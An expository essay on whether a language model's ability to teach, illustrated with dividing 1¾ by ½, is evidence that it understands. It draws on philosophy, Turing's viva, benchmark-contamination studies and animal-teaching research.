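# Teaching as Evidence of Understanding in Language Models

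## The question and where it comes from

A language model is a computer program that produces text, and assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on language models. Researchers usually test what a model understands by asking it questions and counting the right answers. Another approach is to have the model teach by explaining a solution to a learner who doesn't know it, answering the learner's questions and responding to their mistakes. This approach has a much longer history as a way of examining people. People disagree about how strongly successful teaching indicates that a model understands the material.

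When a language model correctly answers that 1¾ ÷ ½ is 3½, it may have applied the "invert and multiply" rule that schoolchildren learn, which turns the second fraction upside down and multiplies: 7/4 × 2/1 = 14/4 = 3½. Or this exact problem may have been in its training text. Neither route requires knowing why the rule works. Dividing by ½ means finding how many halves fit into 1¾. Every whole contains two halves, so the answer is twice 1¾, which is why the upside-down fraction has a 2 in it. Someone who sees this has understanding-why, a grasp of the reasons something is so rather than only the knowledge that it is so. Answer-matching is producing a right answer from stored or superficially similar cases without grasping why it is right.

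Someone who understands division by fractions and someone who only knows the rule will both write 3½ for 1¾ ÷ ½. Teaching a pupil takes more than getting the right answer. Suppose a pupil cuts 1¾ metres of ribbon into half-metre pieces, gets three pieces with a quarter of a metre left over, and reports 3¼. A teacher has to notice that the 3 is a number of pieces while the ¼ is a length in metres, and that the leftover ribbon is half a piece. Another pupil reports 7/8, having divided by two instead of by a half. The rule alone doesn't tell a teacher how to reply to either pupil, so a good reply seems to show something beyond knowledge of the rule. However, schoolteachers know these mistakes well and have written about them, and language models learn from what teachers write, so a model that replies well may be repeating a teacher's explanation.

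### Aristotle on teaching and on reciting

In *Metaphysics* I.1, Aristotle compares two people who can treat the sick. One has experience and remembers that a remedy helped Callias and Socrates when they had a certain disease. The other has what Aristotle calls art, a general judgement that the remedy helps everyone of a certain constitution who has the disease. Aristotle grants that people with experience succeed more often than people with theory and no practice, but they know only that the remedy works, not why. He adds that the ability to teach is a general sign of knowing why, and that people with only experience lack it.

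Cochran (2020), in *Aristotle's Notion of Teaching*, reconstructs the reasoning behind the remark. For Aristotle, to teach something is to state its explanation, and to know it in the full sense is to grasp that explanation. A person who teaches therefore displays the knowledge that was in doubt. But this argument relies on a demanding idea of teaching. Cochran also cites a passage in which Aristotle holds that a teacher necessarily has the knowledge he teaches. If the word "teach" includes that requirement, then "it can teach, so it knows" is true by definition and useless as a test, because an observer would have to establish that the speaker knows fractions before calling a lesson on them teaching. A usable test has to describe teaching by what an observer can see, such as the explanation given and what the pupil can do afterwards.

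Aristotle gives the opposite warning in Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he discusses lack of self-control and asks how someone can know that an act is wrong and do it anyway. Such people often say all the right things, which suggests that they do know. Aristotle answers that their words don't prove it. People in the grip of passion can recite scientific proofs and the verses of the philosopher Empedocles, and beginners can string together the phrases of a subject they don't yet know. He says that knowledge has to become part of a person, which takes time, and he compares people who speak before then to actors.

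Both passages use the Greek noun *sēmeion*, a sign. Aristotle says in the *Metaphysics* that the ability to teach is a sign of knowledge, but in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that saying the words that come from knowledge is not. The two remarks are consistent, since reciting a proof is different from teaching it. Still, most of a lesson consists of words, and an actor could memorize a whole lesson. Aristotle saw that teachers face the same uncertainty about their pupils. In a later book of the *Metaphysics*, which Cochran discusses, he compares this uncertainty to a painting of Hermes by Pauson, an artist known for fooling the eye, because one cannot tell whether the pupil's knowledge is inside him or outside. The teacher finds out by getting the pupil to use the knowledge on his own.

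### Turing's oral examination

The mathematician Alan Turing brought this kind of check to machines. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. One objection he considered came from a lecture Professor Jefferson had given the year before. Jefferson would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that examiners already play his game, with one player left out, in the viva voce, an oral examination used to find out whether someone really understands a thing or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

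He then imagined a viva with a machine that had written the line comparing someone to a summer's day. The interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The interrogator suggests "a winter's day," which would scan, but the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. The interrogator then asks whether Mr. Pickwick, the Dickens character, reminds the machine of Christmas, and it says that he does, in a way. The interrogator objects that Christmas is a winter's day and that Pickwick would hardly mind the comparison. The machine doubts that the interrogator is serious, because "a winter's day" means a typical one, and Christmas is special.

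The dialogue is hard to prepare for because each question builds on the previous answer. The witness needs to know about metre for the first reply, then the connotations of winter, then the difference between a typical case and an unusual one, and none of this knowledge is in the sonnet. Jefferson had dismissed artificial signs of feeling as "an easy contrivance". Turing took the phrase to cover things like a recording of someone reading a sonnet, with a switch to turn it on, and he did not think Jefferson would apply it to a machine that kept giving answers this good. He was guessing about Jefferson, and he wrote both sides of the dialogue himself.

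A viva on the sum could run the same way. The examiner might ask whether it would work as well to turn the first fraction over instead. That gives 4/7 × 1/2 = 2/7, which answers a different question, namely how much of 1¾ fits into a half. A candidate who knew only the rule could say that this isn't how it's done, but would probably get stuck if asked what the 2/7 means.

Machines can draw on far more recorded text now than they could in 1950. Philosophers have long imagined machines that converse by using enormous look-up tables, and in John Searle's Chinese room, a man answers messages in Chinese by following a book of instructions. A language model has learned from more text than any person could read. That text may include Turing's 1950 paper, which is on the web, so a model that replies "it wouldn't scan" may be quoting him.

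### How a language model comes by its answers

Developers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. For a passage of tokens x₁, …, xₙ, training lowers the quantity

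−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which is large when the model gave the real continuation little chance. Pre-training, as developers call this first stage, runs over billions or trillions of examples, by the account in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the examples come from across the internet. Post-training follows. In mathematics it often consists of rewarding the model for outputs whose correctness can be checked.

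Next-token training does not separately test a model's reasons for an answer. After "1¾ ÷ ½ =", the model's score improves when it gives "3½" a higher probability, regardless of how it does so. Rewarding correct final answers also leaves the reasons untested. A model may still come to grasp division, because no collection of text contains every possible division problem, and a model that had learned how division works would predict unfamiliar answers better than one that had memorized a list. Training can produce either kind of model, and one right answer is not enough to tell them apart.

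Researchers mostly judge language models by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for marking the answers. MMLU, a well-known one, has thousands of multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic and professional subjects. The weak point of benchmarks is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data contains test questions, answers or standard explanations. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes several ways this happens. Software that collects web pages may pick up a benchmark's own files. Blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups may repeat its problems. Question-and-answer sets used in later training may closely resemble it, and some developers deliberately add test items to the training data to raise their models' scores.

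SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software faults that a model has to repair, and for a time most developers reported their scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of three leading models of the time, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original human repair, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks. Google's model did so for one task when given only the task's identification number. OpenAI compared this to giving students the problems and solutions before the exam, and stopped reporting the score.

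In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on text containing between zero and 3,162 copies of a test of 5,000 competition mathematics problems with worked solutions. Models trained on ten copies or fewer scored about as badly as models that had never seen the test. At around a hundred copies, scores jumped to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems but kept the numbers, or changed the numbers but kept the wording, scores fell to almost zero. These models were tiny by current standards and had almost no mathematical ability, so the result does not carry over directly to large ones. But it shows that a model can write out a correct solution, including the working, from memorised text alone, much like Aristotle's reciter of proofs.

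Changing the numbers revealed answer-matching in those models, but it will not reveal every kind. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for training items that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. They searched the data behind Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish their training text, and found at least one such item for every problem in one programming benchmark and for 76% of the problems in another. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the matches. They also trained Olmo 3 on disguised versions of half the items in a benchmark of reasoning puzzles. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86–88%, and it rose just as much on the half whose disguised versions the model had not seen. Accuracy stayed flat on a related benchmark of detective puzzles, but this is weak evidence that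 the gain does not spread, because the model was already close to guessing. In one of the programming tests, the gain did spread to a related benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that such scores are partly shallow, but explicitly reject the view that they are illusory.

In the running example, then, a model could get 2¼ ÷ ¾ right without having been trained on it, because it was trained on many problems of the same form. That is more than rote memory, but it may still fall short of understanding-why.

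Nor can an examiner simply check for contamination and set it aside. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no detection method reliable across all kinds of contamination and model, and concludes that one can rarely rule contamination out. The damage depends on what one wants from the score. In a comparison of 47 public models, *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) found that contamination mostly raised all the scores together and left the ranking alone. That is reassuring for someone choosing between models, and much less so for someone asking whether a particular model grasps what it answers, since that question concerns the absolute score. (A right answer to a problem that nobody had solved before is another matter, because there was no answer to store. Fractions are not like that.)

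### Explanations can be stored answers too

Asking a model to explain "invert and multiply" doesn't settle whether it understands the rule, because the web is full of explanations that use ribbons, pizzas and measuring cups. A model can match an explanation to a request just as it can match an answer to an arithmetic problem.

Developers now also generate teaching text for training. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a small mathematics model, lists synthetic documents in the style of textbooks, lecture notes and conversations between teachers and students. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that the developers of a larger family of models had two models act out tutoring sessions. The model playing the student saw only the problem, while the one playing the teacher also had the reference answer, usually without a worked solution, and was instructed never to reveal the answer. The developers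 added 8.1 million of these dialogues to the pre-training data to show models how a solver responds to feedback. Most of the text is the student's, but the teacher's messages are also included. A model may therefore have been trained on millions of examples of a patient tutor giving hints and asking the pupil to check a step, so teaching in this manner is weak evidence that it understands the mathematics.

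### Three separate questions

Discussions of AI tutors easily confuse three questions: whether a model understands why 1¾ ÷ ½ is 3½, whether it can teach this, and whether its teaching is evidence of whether it understands. The answers can differ. A model might understand the division but teach it badly, for instance by announcing 3½ before the pupil has had a chance to think. Many pupils learn from printed textbooks, which understand nothing, and a model's lesson might work for the same reason.

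Whether teaching is evidence of understanding depends on the lesson requested. A standard explanation of "invert and multiply" is equally likely from a model that understands the rule and one that has memorized the explanation, so it hardly distinguishes them. A fitting reply to the pupil who said 3¼ distinguishes them better, unless the reply was already in the training text, as it may well have been for such a common mistake.

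Chen, Grimm and colleagues point out in *Machine understanding* (2026) that researchers who measure a system's performance often leave it unclear whether the performance is meant to be the understanding or only a sign of it. Someone who thinks that understanding a sum consists, at least partly, in being able to explain it and answer questions about it will take a good enough lesson as a direct measurement of understanding. Someone who thinks that understanding is a matter of what is inside the model will want to know what produced the lesson, and may still doubt that the model understands even after every pupil has got the sum right.

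## What understanding is, and whether explaining is part of it

Chen and colleagues use two imaginary systems to show why it matters whether a good performance is the understanding itself or only a sign of it. Both systems predict how far an object will fall in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP holds a table of past measurements and returns the entry for the time in question. EQUATION calculates the distance d from the formula

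d = ½ × g × t²,

where t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second every second. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION only 76%. EQUATION does worse because its formula ignores air resistance, which affected the real falls in LOOK-UP's table.

Two scientists, whom Chen and colleagues call Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode, could agree on all of this and still disagree about which system understands falling objects more deeply. Dr Benchmark holds an ability-based account, on which understanding consists in what a system can do. Dr Benchmark thinks that scoring well is at least part of understanding, and so prefers LOOK-UP. Dr Decode holds a model-based account, on which understanding consists in what a system has inside, such as a representation of how things depend on each other. Dr Decode thinks that a score is only indirect evidence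 of understanding, and prefers EQUATION because its formula captures how distance depends on time.

Someone who holds an ability-based account doesn't have to favour LOOK-UP, though. Suppose the table has entries only for whole seconds. For a fall of 1.5 seconds, EQUATION gives about 11 metres and LOOK-UP has no entry. Anyone who counts performance on new cases will prefer EQUATION too, and AI researchers mostly do count it, since they often design benchmarks to go beyond the training data. The two accounts still differ on cases where both systems can give the same answers, such as times in the table for objects that air resistance barely slows. In those cases, there is a difference in understanding only on a model-based account.

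But looking inside a system is hard. Researchers trained a language model on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, then applied probes, small programs that try to read information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered the state of the board. Another model, trained on taxi routes, predicted routes well, but its predictions taken together implied streets that could not exist. Chen and colleagues cite both cases and add that a representation may be present but have no effect. We would hesitate to say that someone understood Newton's law of gravitation if their brain encoded it but they kept misapplying it.

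"Invert and multiply" belongs with EQUATION in this comparison because it is short and exact and works for fractions nobody has divided before. Testing people who have the rule on new fractions therefore can't show whether they also know why it works. Chen and colleagues allow for such differences in depth, and describe one view on which Newton's laws of motion give a deeper model than Kepler's laws of planetary motion, because Kepler's laws follow from Newton's. The rule for fractions likewise follows from what it means to divide, so a test of understanding-why has to check whether someone understands that connection.

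### Hills's six abilities

*Understanding* (Sullivan, 2017) adapts a story from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard about a man who comes home to find his house in flames. The fire marshal tells him that a box of old 9-volt batteries sparked and started the fire. The man knows roughly how such batteries work, so he sees how the fire started and how he could have prevented it. He tells his young daughter only that old batteries caught fire. She now knows the cause, but she doesn't understand why the house burned down. A pupil who has heard that the answer is 3½ "because you turn the half over" is in the daughter's position.

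Most philosophers who discuss such cases put the difference down to what the father can do and the daughter can't. Alison Hills has given a demanding list of these abilities, which Sullivan quotes. In the list, p is the fact that someone understands and q is the reason for it, while p′ and q′ are a similar fact and its reason. Here p can be that 1¾ ÷ ½ is 3½, and q that every whole contains two halves. For the similar case, p′ can be that 1¾ ÷ ¼ is 7, and q′ that every whole contains four quarters. Someone who understands why p can:

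1. Follow another person's explanation of why p. The pupil hears that each metre of ribbon makes two half-metre pieces, and sees how this leads to 3½.
2. Explain why p in their own words. The pupil drops the ribbon and talks about filling half-litre jugs from 1¾ litres of water.
3. Conclude p from q. Knowing only that every whole contains two halves, the pupil works out that 1¾ contains 3½ of them.
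4. Conclude p′ from q′. Knowing that every whole contains four quarters, the pupil works out that 1¾ ÷ ¼ is 7.
5. Give the right explanation, q, for p. The pupil sees the finished sum and points to the two halves in every whole, where another might say "you flip the second one".
6. Give the right explanation, q′, for p′. The pupil sees that 1¾ ÷ ¼ is 7 and points to the four quarters.

On this account, a person who lacks any of the six abilities doesn't understand why p. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* notes Hills's qualifications that people can have the abilities to different degrees and that some cases may call for further abilities.

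Three of the six abilities consist in giving an explanation, so for Hills explaining is part of understanding. But the list omits much of teaching. None of the abilities requires anyone else to learn anything, or involves working out why a pupil got 3¼. How closely the similar case must resemble the original also matters. For example, 1¾ ÷ ¾ is 2⅓ because every whole contains one and a third three-quarters. Someone who has learned only the pattern "two halves, four quarters" will get stuck there, but could easily pass a test that uses only halves and quarters.

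The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by Christoph Kelp to accounts of this kind. He imagines a being that knows everything, including what follows from what, but is entirely passive and never draws an inference. He argues that this being surely understands everything, so understanding can't require using one's knowledge. A defender of ability accounts can deny that knowing everything amounts to understanding it. A simpler answer is that people keep abilities they aren't using, just as a potter still has the ability to make vases while she is asleep.

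Sullivan instead objects to Hills's description of these abilities as practical know-how. Centring clay on a potter's wheel is know-how, and instructional videos alone won't teach it because the potter has to feel the clay. Nothing on Hills's list requires that kind of experience. Following an explanation takes the same comprehension of sentences that let the daughter learn about the batteries. Drawing a conclusion takes judgement, but so does a detective's knowledge that a source is trustworthy, which is ordinary knowledge of a fact. Sullivan also argues that any real ability survives small changes in conditions, so anyone with abilities 3 and 5 also has 4 and 6, their counterparts for similar cases.

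Sullivan accepts that the listed abilities are part of understanding-why, but her argument makes explaining look less impressive. In her story the father adds that 9-volt batteries are more prone to sparking than AA batteries because of their design, and the daughter tells a friend much the same in her own words. When the friend asks why the design causes sparks, the daughter doesn't know. Sullivan takes this to show that putting a simple explanation in one's own words is an ordinary language ability. The story also suggests testing an explainer with follow-up questions, because the daughter's explanation sounded fine and only her friend's question showed how much she understood.

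Sullivan distinguishes having an ability from being able to do something once. A beginner who plays with clay and happens to produce a vase was able to make a vase, but she doesn't have the ability to make vases. The small models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained were in a similar position, since they failed once the numbers changed. If real abilities survive small changes, as Sullivan says, then an examiner of language models has to test similar cases to find out whether an ability is real.

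### What the concept is for

Hannon (2019), in *What's the Point of Understanding?*, asks why people have a concept of understanding at all, and proposes that they use it to identify good explainers. People want explanations, partly to predict and control what happens around them and partly from curiosity. Nobody can work everything out alone, so it helps to be able to mark who can supply an explanation. The explanation has to be correct, so a street psychic who blames a struggling marriage on clashing zodiac signs isn't a good explainer, even to a client who believes in astrology. Hannon also leans towards the view that the standard varies with the audience, so someone could count as understanding a subject in a third-grade classroom but not at a meeting of experts.

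This may seem backwards, because a good explainer is surely someone who understands. Hannon replies that anyone who says so must still say what understanding is, whereas he can say what makes a good explainer by looking at what people need when they want something explained.

If Hannon is right, a model that explains division well has the feature that the word "understands" exists to mark, which would be a strong reason to take teaching seriously as a test. But his account is about people, and he expressly sets animals aside. A person who can consistently explain a subject well has usually understood it, so people had little need for a concept that distinguished explaining well from understanding. A machine trained on a vast number of textbook explanations is a new kind of case, and the concept's history doesn't settle how to classify it.

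Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, reverse Hannon's thesis, arguing that the concept's main purpose is to track robust competence, the ability to succeed reliably across many situations, including unfamiliar ones. People need to know whom to trust and whom to learn from, but they usually see only a little of anyone's past performance, often under easy conditions. It is quicker to probe for understanding, for instance by asking for the principle behind something or posing a "what if" question. Looking for good explainers is one way to do this, so on this view explaining matters because it is a sign of robust competence.

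For the philosopher Robert Brandom, understanding a subject is no more than being competent at it. Queloz and Beckmann quote his view that a mathematics student should practise the moves until he masters them, rather than wait for an "inner light" to go on. They reply that two people with the same record can still organize the subject differently in their minds, and that this difference will matter when a new problem comes up. They define understanding as having a mental model that captures the structure of a subject and helps to predict and compress data about it. Their account is therefore model-based, but it also emphasizes abilities.

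Nobody can observe a mental model directly, so Queloz and Beckmann list five indicators of one:

- principled explanation, which states the underlying idea concisely and leaves out incidental detail;
- accurate prediction of new data;
- success on hard cases that the person has not seen before;
- handling counterfactuals, or questions about what would happen if conditions were different;
- patterned error, in which mistakes follow from the limits of the person's assumptions and are not erratic.

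All five apply to the sum. An examiner could ask for the reason behind the rule, or ask whether 1¾ ÷ ⅝ will come out above or below 1¾ before anyone calculates it. A hard case might be a ribbon problem with an awkward piece left over. A counterfactual question would be what happens to the answer if the pieces are half as long (it doubles, to 7). Errors are informative too. The pupil who got 3¼ by adding a quarter of a metre to three pieces would presumably say that 1¼ ÷ ½ is 2¼, when it is 2½. This pattern suggests that the pupil has an idea of what division is and has gone wrong at one particular point.

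A prepared lecture shows only the first indicator. A lesson in which the pupil interrupts and asks about other cases can show all five, which is a reason to prefer it as a test. Even then, the indicators are fallible. Queloz and Beckmann say the indicators work because it is hard, "at least for human agents", to do well on all of them consistently without a mental model. Whether it is equally hard for a language model is an empirical question. They also remark that some of the least comprehensible lectures come from people who understand their subject best, so a bad lesson is weak evidence that the teacher lacks understanding.

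### Understanding that stays unspoken

The reference to compression in Queloz and Beckmann's definition comes from information theory. Let D be some data, M a model of it, and L the length of a description in bits. The model compresses the data if

L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D),

that is, if storing the model plus whatever it fails to predict takes less space than storing the data outright. Take D to be the answers to a thousand known division sums. Someone with the rule for dividing fractions needs to store only the rule, because it predicts every answer and leaves nothing over. A table like LOOK-UP's saves nothing, since it is the data. The term L(D|M) adds up how surprising each item is under the model, which is the quantity that next-token training lowers.

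People have to do more than predict. They also need models that they can remember and work with in their heads, display briefly to someone who is deciding whether to trust them, and pass on to a student. Queloz and Beckmann express the combined aim as finding the M that minimizes

L(D_future|M) + λL(M),

where D_future is data still to come and λ says how much simplicity counts against accuracy. The social demands push people towards a small L(M), such as a few principles that fit into a lesson. A system that only has to predict is under much less pressure to be simple. It will tend towards what Queloz and Beckmann call opaque understanding, in which a vast and tangled model predicts very well but nobody can communicate what is in it. They place many deep learning systems and large climate models in this group.

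A system might understand fractions well enough to divide them without error, yet be unable to explain how. If it failed a teaching test, the result would show that it can't convey whatever understanding it has, but not whether it has any. Language models complicate this because they can nearly always produce an explanation, whether or not it is related to how they reach their answers.

Queloz and Beckmann have an example that helps here. The astronomer Tycho Brahe left a long catalogue of planetary positions. Kepler compressed it into three laws by finding regularities in how planets move. A stenographer could also compress it, by finding regularities in how Brahe wrote and using shorthand for repeated terms. Both would have a shorter book, but the stenographer's would say nothing about where Venus will be next month. A language model could learn from lessons on fractions in either way.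 It might pick up how fractions work, or it might pick up how teachers write about them, and the second could be enough for a convincing lesson. (Researchers have found models that explain a concept correctly and then fail to apply it, which is what one would expect from the second.)

People can know things they can't put into words, too. Philosophers often cite chicken sexers, who sort newly hatched chicks into males and females, as experts who get it right without being able to say how. A chess grandmaster can sense that a position is bad before finding any reason. If these people understand what they are doing, then understanding doesn't require being able to explain.

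Hannon would say that skill differs from understanding-why. A baseball player may understand how to catch a fly ball without having an explanation of how he does it. Hannon's other reply concerns people who have an explanation but can't communicate it. Barney, for example, saw how the milk got on the floor but can't speak or write. Hannon says that if Barney really understands why the milk is there, he must be able to explain it to himself. Hannon accepts that infants therefore lack understanding-why, and he thinks we are being courteous when we say a small child "understands" photosynthesis.

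Queloz and Beckmann reply that a mental model can be tacit. They say the grandmaster has one, and that it shows in her play even though she can't state its contents. Tacit models also involve compression, since nobody could store every position separately and still handle new ones.

The grandmaster is a harder case than the chicken sexer for anyone who ties understanding to explaining. Her judgement of a position changes sensibly if someone moves one pawn, and she can handle positions that nobody has reached before. She therefore meets at least three of the five indicators. The chicken sexer only gives one of two answers about each chick, which is much weaker evidence of understanding, and his skill may lie mostly in a trained eye. Queloz and Beckmann themselves say that robust competence can rest on things other than a mental model, and they give the example of Achilles, who wins battles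 largely through reflexes, strength and speed. Hannon's distinction therefore handles the chicken sexer fairly well, but it seems forced to say that the grandmaster has no grasp of why her position is bad.

The grandmaster may still be able to teach. Hannon allows that showing someone what happened can count as explaining it, and she can play out the losing line on the board. His reply about Barney is less useful to an examiner, who can't hear what someone explains to himself. Checking a language model for a private explanation would mean looking inside it, as Dr Decode wanted to do.

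### Perfect answers without understanding

Two thought experiments describe systems that answer perfectly but, according to their inventors, understand nothing. In John Searle's Chinese room, a man answers Chinese messages by following a book of instructions. People outside take him for a Chinese speaker, but he doesn't know what any of the messages mean. If the messages asked for help with fractions, his replies could make up an excellent lesson on fractions.

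The best-known answer is the systems reply, which Searle discussed when he published the argument in 1980. According to this reply, the man is only one part of a larger system that includes the book, and the whole system may understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle responded that the man could memorize the book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Defenders of the reply say he would be running a second system in his head, whose knowledge he can't use when he thinks in English.

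The exchange has no agreed winner, but it does show that one has to say which system is supposed to understand. Chen and colleagues allow for understanding in what they call a distributed system, such as a language model together with the person prompting it, where no single part need have the understanding. A teacher model with an answer key, or with a person steering it through the lesson, is part of such a system, so a good result may belong to the combination.

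Chen and colleagues also suggest that the Chinese room persuades people partly because a Chinese speaker has an experience of understanding that the man in the room lacks. Some philosophers hold that understanding, or some kinds of it, requires experience, and no lesson could show whether a teacher has that experience.

The philosopher Ned Block proposed a version of Searle's room with no man and a simpler book. Programmers write down in advance every sensible conversation of a certain length. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. It would pass Turing's test for as long as the stored conversations lasted, but it only looks things up. Chen and colleagues think Block's machine fits current debates about "mere retrieval" better than Searle's room does.

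Block used his machine to attack the idea that intelligence simply is the capacity to behave in a certain way. The usual reply is that nobody could build the machine. If an examiner can choose among a thousand sensible remarks at each turn, thirty turns allow 10⁹⁰ different conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block granted that the machine was impractical but said that this didn't matter. A machine can be a fair counterexample to a definition even if it is impossible to build.

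Block's argument is therefore a serious objection to an ability-based account that looks only at outward behaviour, but a much weaker one to the claim that behaviour is good evidence of understanding. A language model is far too small to be Block's machine, so if it kept teaching well through a long and unpredictable conversation, it would have to be using a method that needs less storage than looking up each reply. But stored explanations could cover most of a short standard lesson on a school topic, so the likelihood ratio of such a lesson (how much likelier it is from a model that understands than from one that doesn't) may be close to 1.

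In the table, successful teaching means that a model explains division by fractions to a pupil, who can then solve problems the lesson didn't cover.

| Account | What it would prove | What it would suggest | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability-based, with Hills's list | The model can give a working explanation, which is part of understanding | It has the other abilities too | Whether it can handle similar cases itself |
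| Model-based | Nothing by itself | The model represents how division works | Whether the lesson came from that representation or from stored explanations |
| Hannon | The model explained well this time | It is a good explainer, which is what "understands" marks in people | Whether a concept made for people fits a machine |
| Queloz and Beckmann | Nothing by itself | Robust competence, more strongly if the pupil's questions drew on several indicators | Whether the model learned how fractions work or how teachers write about them |
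| Any account that also requires experience | Nothing about experience | Little or nothing about experience | Whether the model experiences anything |

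## What teaching is, and teachers who do not understand

A pupil who can solve new division problems after a lesson has learned something. The pupil's success does not show what the teacher did to bring this about, or whether the teacher had to understand division to do it.

The verb "teach" has two uses. It can describe an attempt, as when a parent complains, "I taught him fractions all evening and he still can't do them." It can also describe a success, as in "she taught him to divide fractions," which normally implies that he now can. On Cochran's reading, Aristotle thinks teaching aims at success, and the teacher's task is complete when students have absorbed the whole account of a subject and can produce it themselves at will.

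An observer can see an attempt to teach in the teacher's explanations, examples and replies, but has to look at the pupil to see whether it succeeded. Someone who has only the pupil's improved score knows that something worked, but not what it was.

### Ants and meerkats

Biologists have had to define teaching for animals that can't say what they are trying to do. In *Lessons from animal teaching*, Hoppitt, Brown and colleagues (2008) describe how early researchers modelled their definition on schoolteachers and required that the tutor intend to educate. This effectively restricted teaching to humans, because it is hard to establish what other animals intend.

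Caro and Hauser (1992), in *Is there teaching in nonhuman animals?*, replaced the intention with conditions that an observer can check. On their definition, an animal A teaches an animal B, which lacks the knowledge or skill in question, if:

- A changes its behaviour only when B is present;
- A pays some cost, or at least gets no immediate benefit;
- A's behaviour encourages or punishes what B does, gives B experience, or sets B an example;
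- as a result, B acquires knowledge or a skill earlier, faster or more efficiently than it otherwise might, or learns something it would not have learned at all.

This definition covers only successful teaching, because it includes a condition about B's learning. It also compares how B did with how B would have done without A. Caro and Hauser argue that A doesn't need to keep track of B's changing skills or attribute mental states to B, since natural selection could favour guided instruction without either.

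The ant *Temnothorax albipennis* seems to meet these conditions. An ant that has found food leads a nest-mate to it by tandem running, in which the leader runs ahead quickly only after the follower taps it with its antennae. Hoppitt and colleagues report that the leader takes four times as long to reach the food as it would alone, while the follower finds the food much sooner than it would by searching alone. The follower also seems to learn the route, because it goes home more directly than the leader did on its own first return. Leaders sometimes carry a nest-mate to the food, which is more efficient, but the passenger usually hangs upside down facing backwards and almost certainly doesn't learn the way. It is hard to see why ants would run in tandem if not to pass on the route. Franks and Richardson (2006), in *Teaching in tandem-running ants*, suggest that the evolution of teaching may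 have depended on how valuable the information is rather than on brain size.

Some biologists object that the leader only tells the follower a fact, and would reserve "teaching" for passing on skills, concepts, rules and strategies. Hoppitt and colleagues reply that much of what human teachers do would then count as telling. That is a fair defence of counting the ants as teachers, but the distinction matters for a test of understanding. A teacher who says that 1¾ ÷ ½ is 3½ has given the pupil a fact about one sum, but the pupil needs something that also applies to other sums.

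Adult meerkats give their pups scorpions to practise on. They often remove the sting for young pups, and hand over more scorpions intact as the pups grow. The adults make this adjustment mostly in response to the sound of the pups' begging calls, rather than by judging what each pup can manage. When researchers played the calls of older pups to groups with young ones, the adults brought live prey that the pups were too young to handle. Adults do monitor pups' progress to some extent, for example by retrieving prey that escapes. The practice also works, since pups that received live, stingless scorpions later outperformed siblings that received dead ones.

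A teacher can therefore adjust a lesson to the pupil without working out what the pupil finds difficult. A language model might likewise simplify its explanation whenever a pupil writes "I don't get it", regardless of what the pupil had not understood. Such a model could easily meet Caro and Hauser's conditions, since it explains fractions when a pupil asks, gains nothing at that moment from doing so, and may help the pupil learn faster. Their definition avoids the circularity in Aristotle's claim that a teacher necessarily knows what he teaches, but it also means that a model's ability to teach implies nothing about what the model understands.

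### Teachers who lack something

Human teachers can also succeed without believing what they teach. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagines a schoolteacher called Stella, in a case quoted in full in Carter and Nickel's *On Testimony and Transmission*. Stella believes in creationism on faith and freely admits that the evidence is against her. She thinks a teacher should present what the evidence best supports, so she consults reliable books, prepares good notes, and tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The children believe her, and Lackey argues that they now know this, though Stella herself doesn't know it because she doesn't believe it.

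Lackey argues against the principle that nobody can give knowledge to a listener without having it first. One reply is that someone earlier in the chain had the knowledge, such as the scientists behind Stella's books. Lackey holds that the children learn because Stella's words are reliable, so it doesn't matter whether someone earlier had the knowledge. Carter and Nickel try to remove the earlier knower by imagining three physicists who detect a new particle, confirm the result and see it published, although all three reject it on religious grounds. Stella then teaches the result to her physics class.

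This dispute matters for language models, whose training text comes largely from people who knew what they were writing about. Pupils might learn from a model's reliable words even if the model knows nothing.

But Stella may understand evolution very well even though she doesn't believe it. Carter and Gordon (2016), in *Objectual Understanding, Factivity and Belief*, imagine her as a university professor who teaches advanced seminars and whose colleagues admire her grasp of how the theory holds together. They deny that she must understand evolution to have got that far, though they admit the inference is tempting. A teaching test relies on the same inference. Stella can follow the theory and explain it in her own words, but she doesn't draw its conclusions from the evidence, and drawing such conclusions is one of Hills's six abilities.

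This seems to fault Stella for the wrong thing. She understands what the evidence supports but doesn't accept it. In setting out the case in her favour, Carter and Gordon compare her with a teacher who has memorised a teaching book and can't see how its pieces fit together. An examiner of language models is worried about the memoriser, and Stella's success doesn't show that a memoriser could teach as well as she does.

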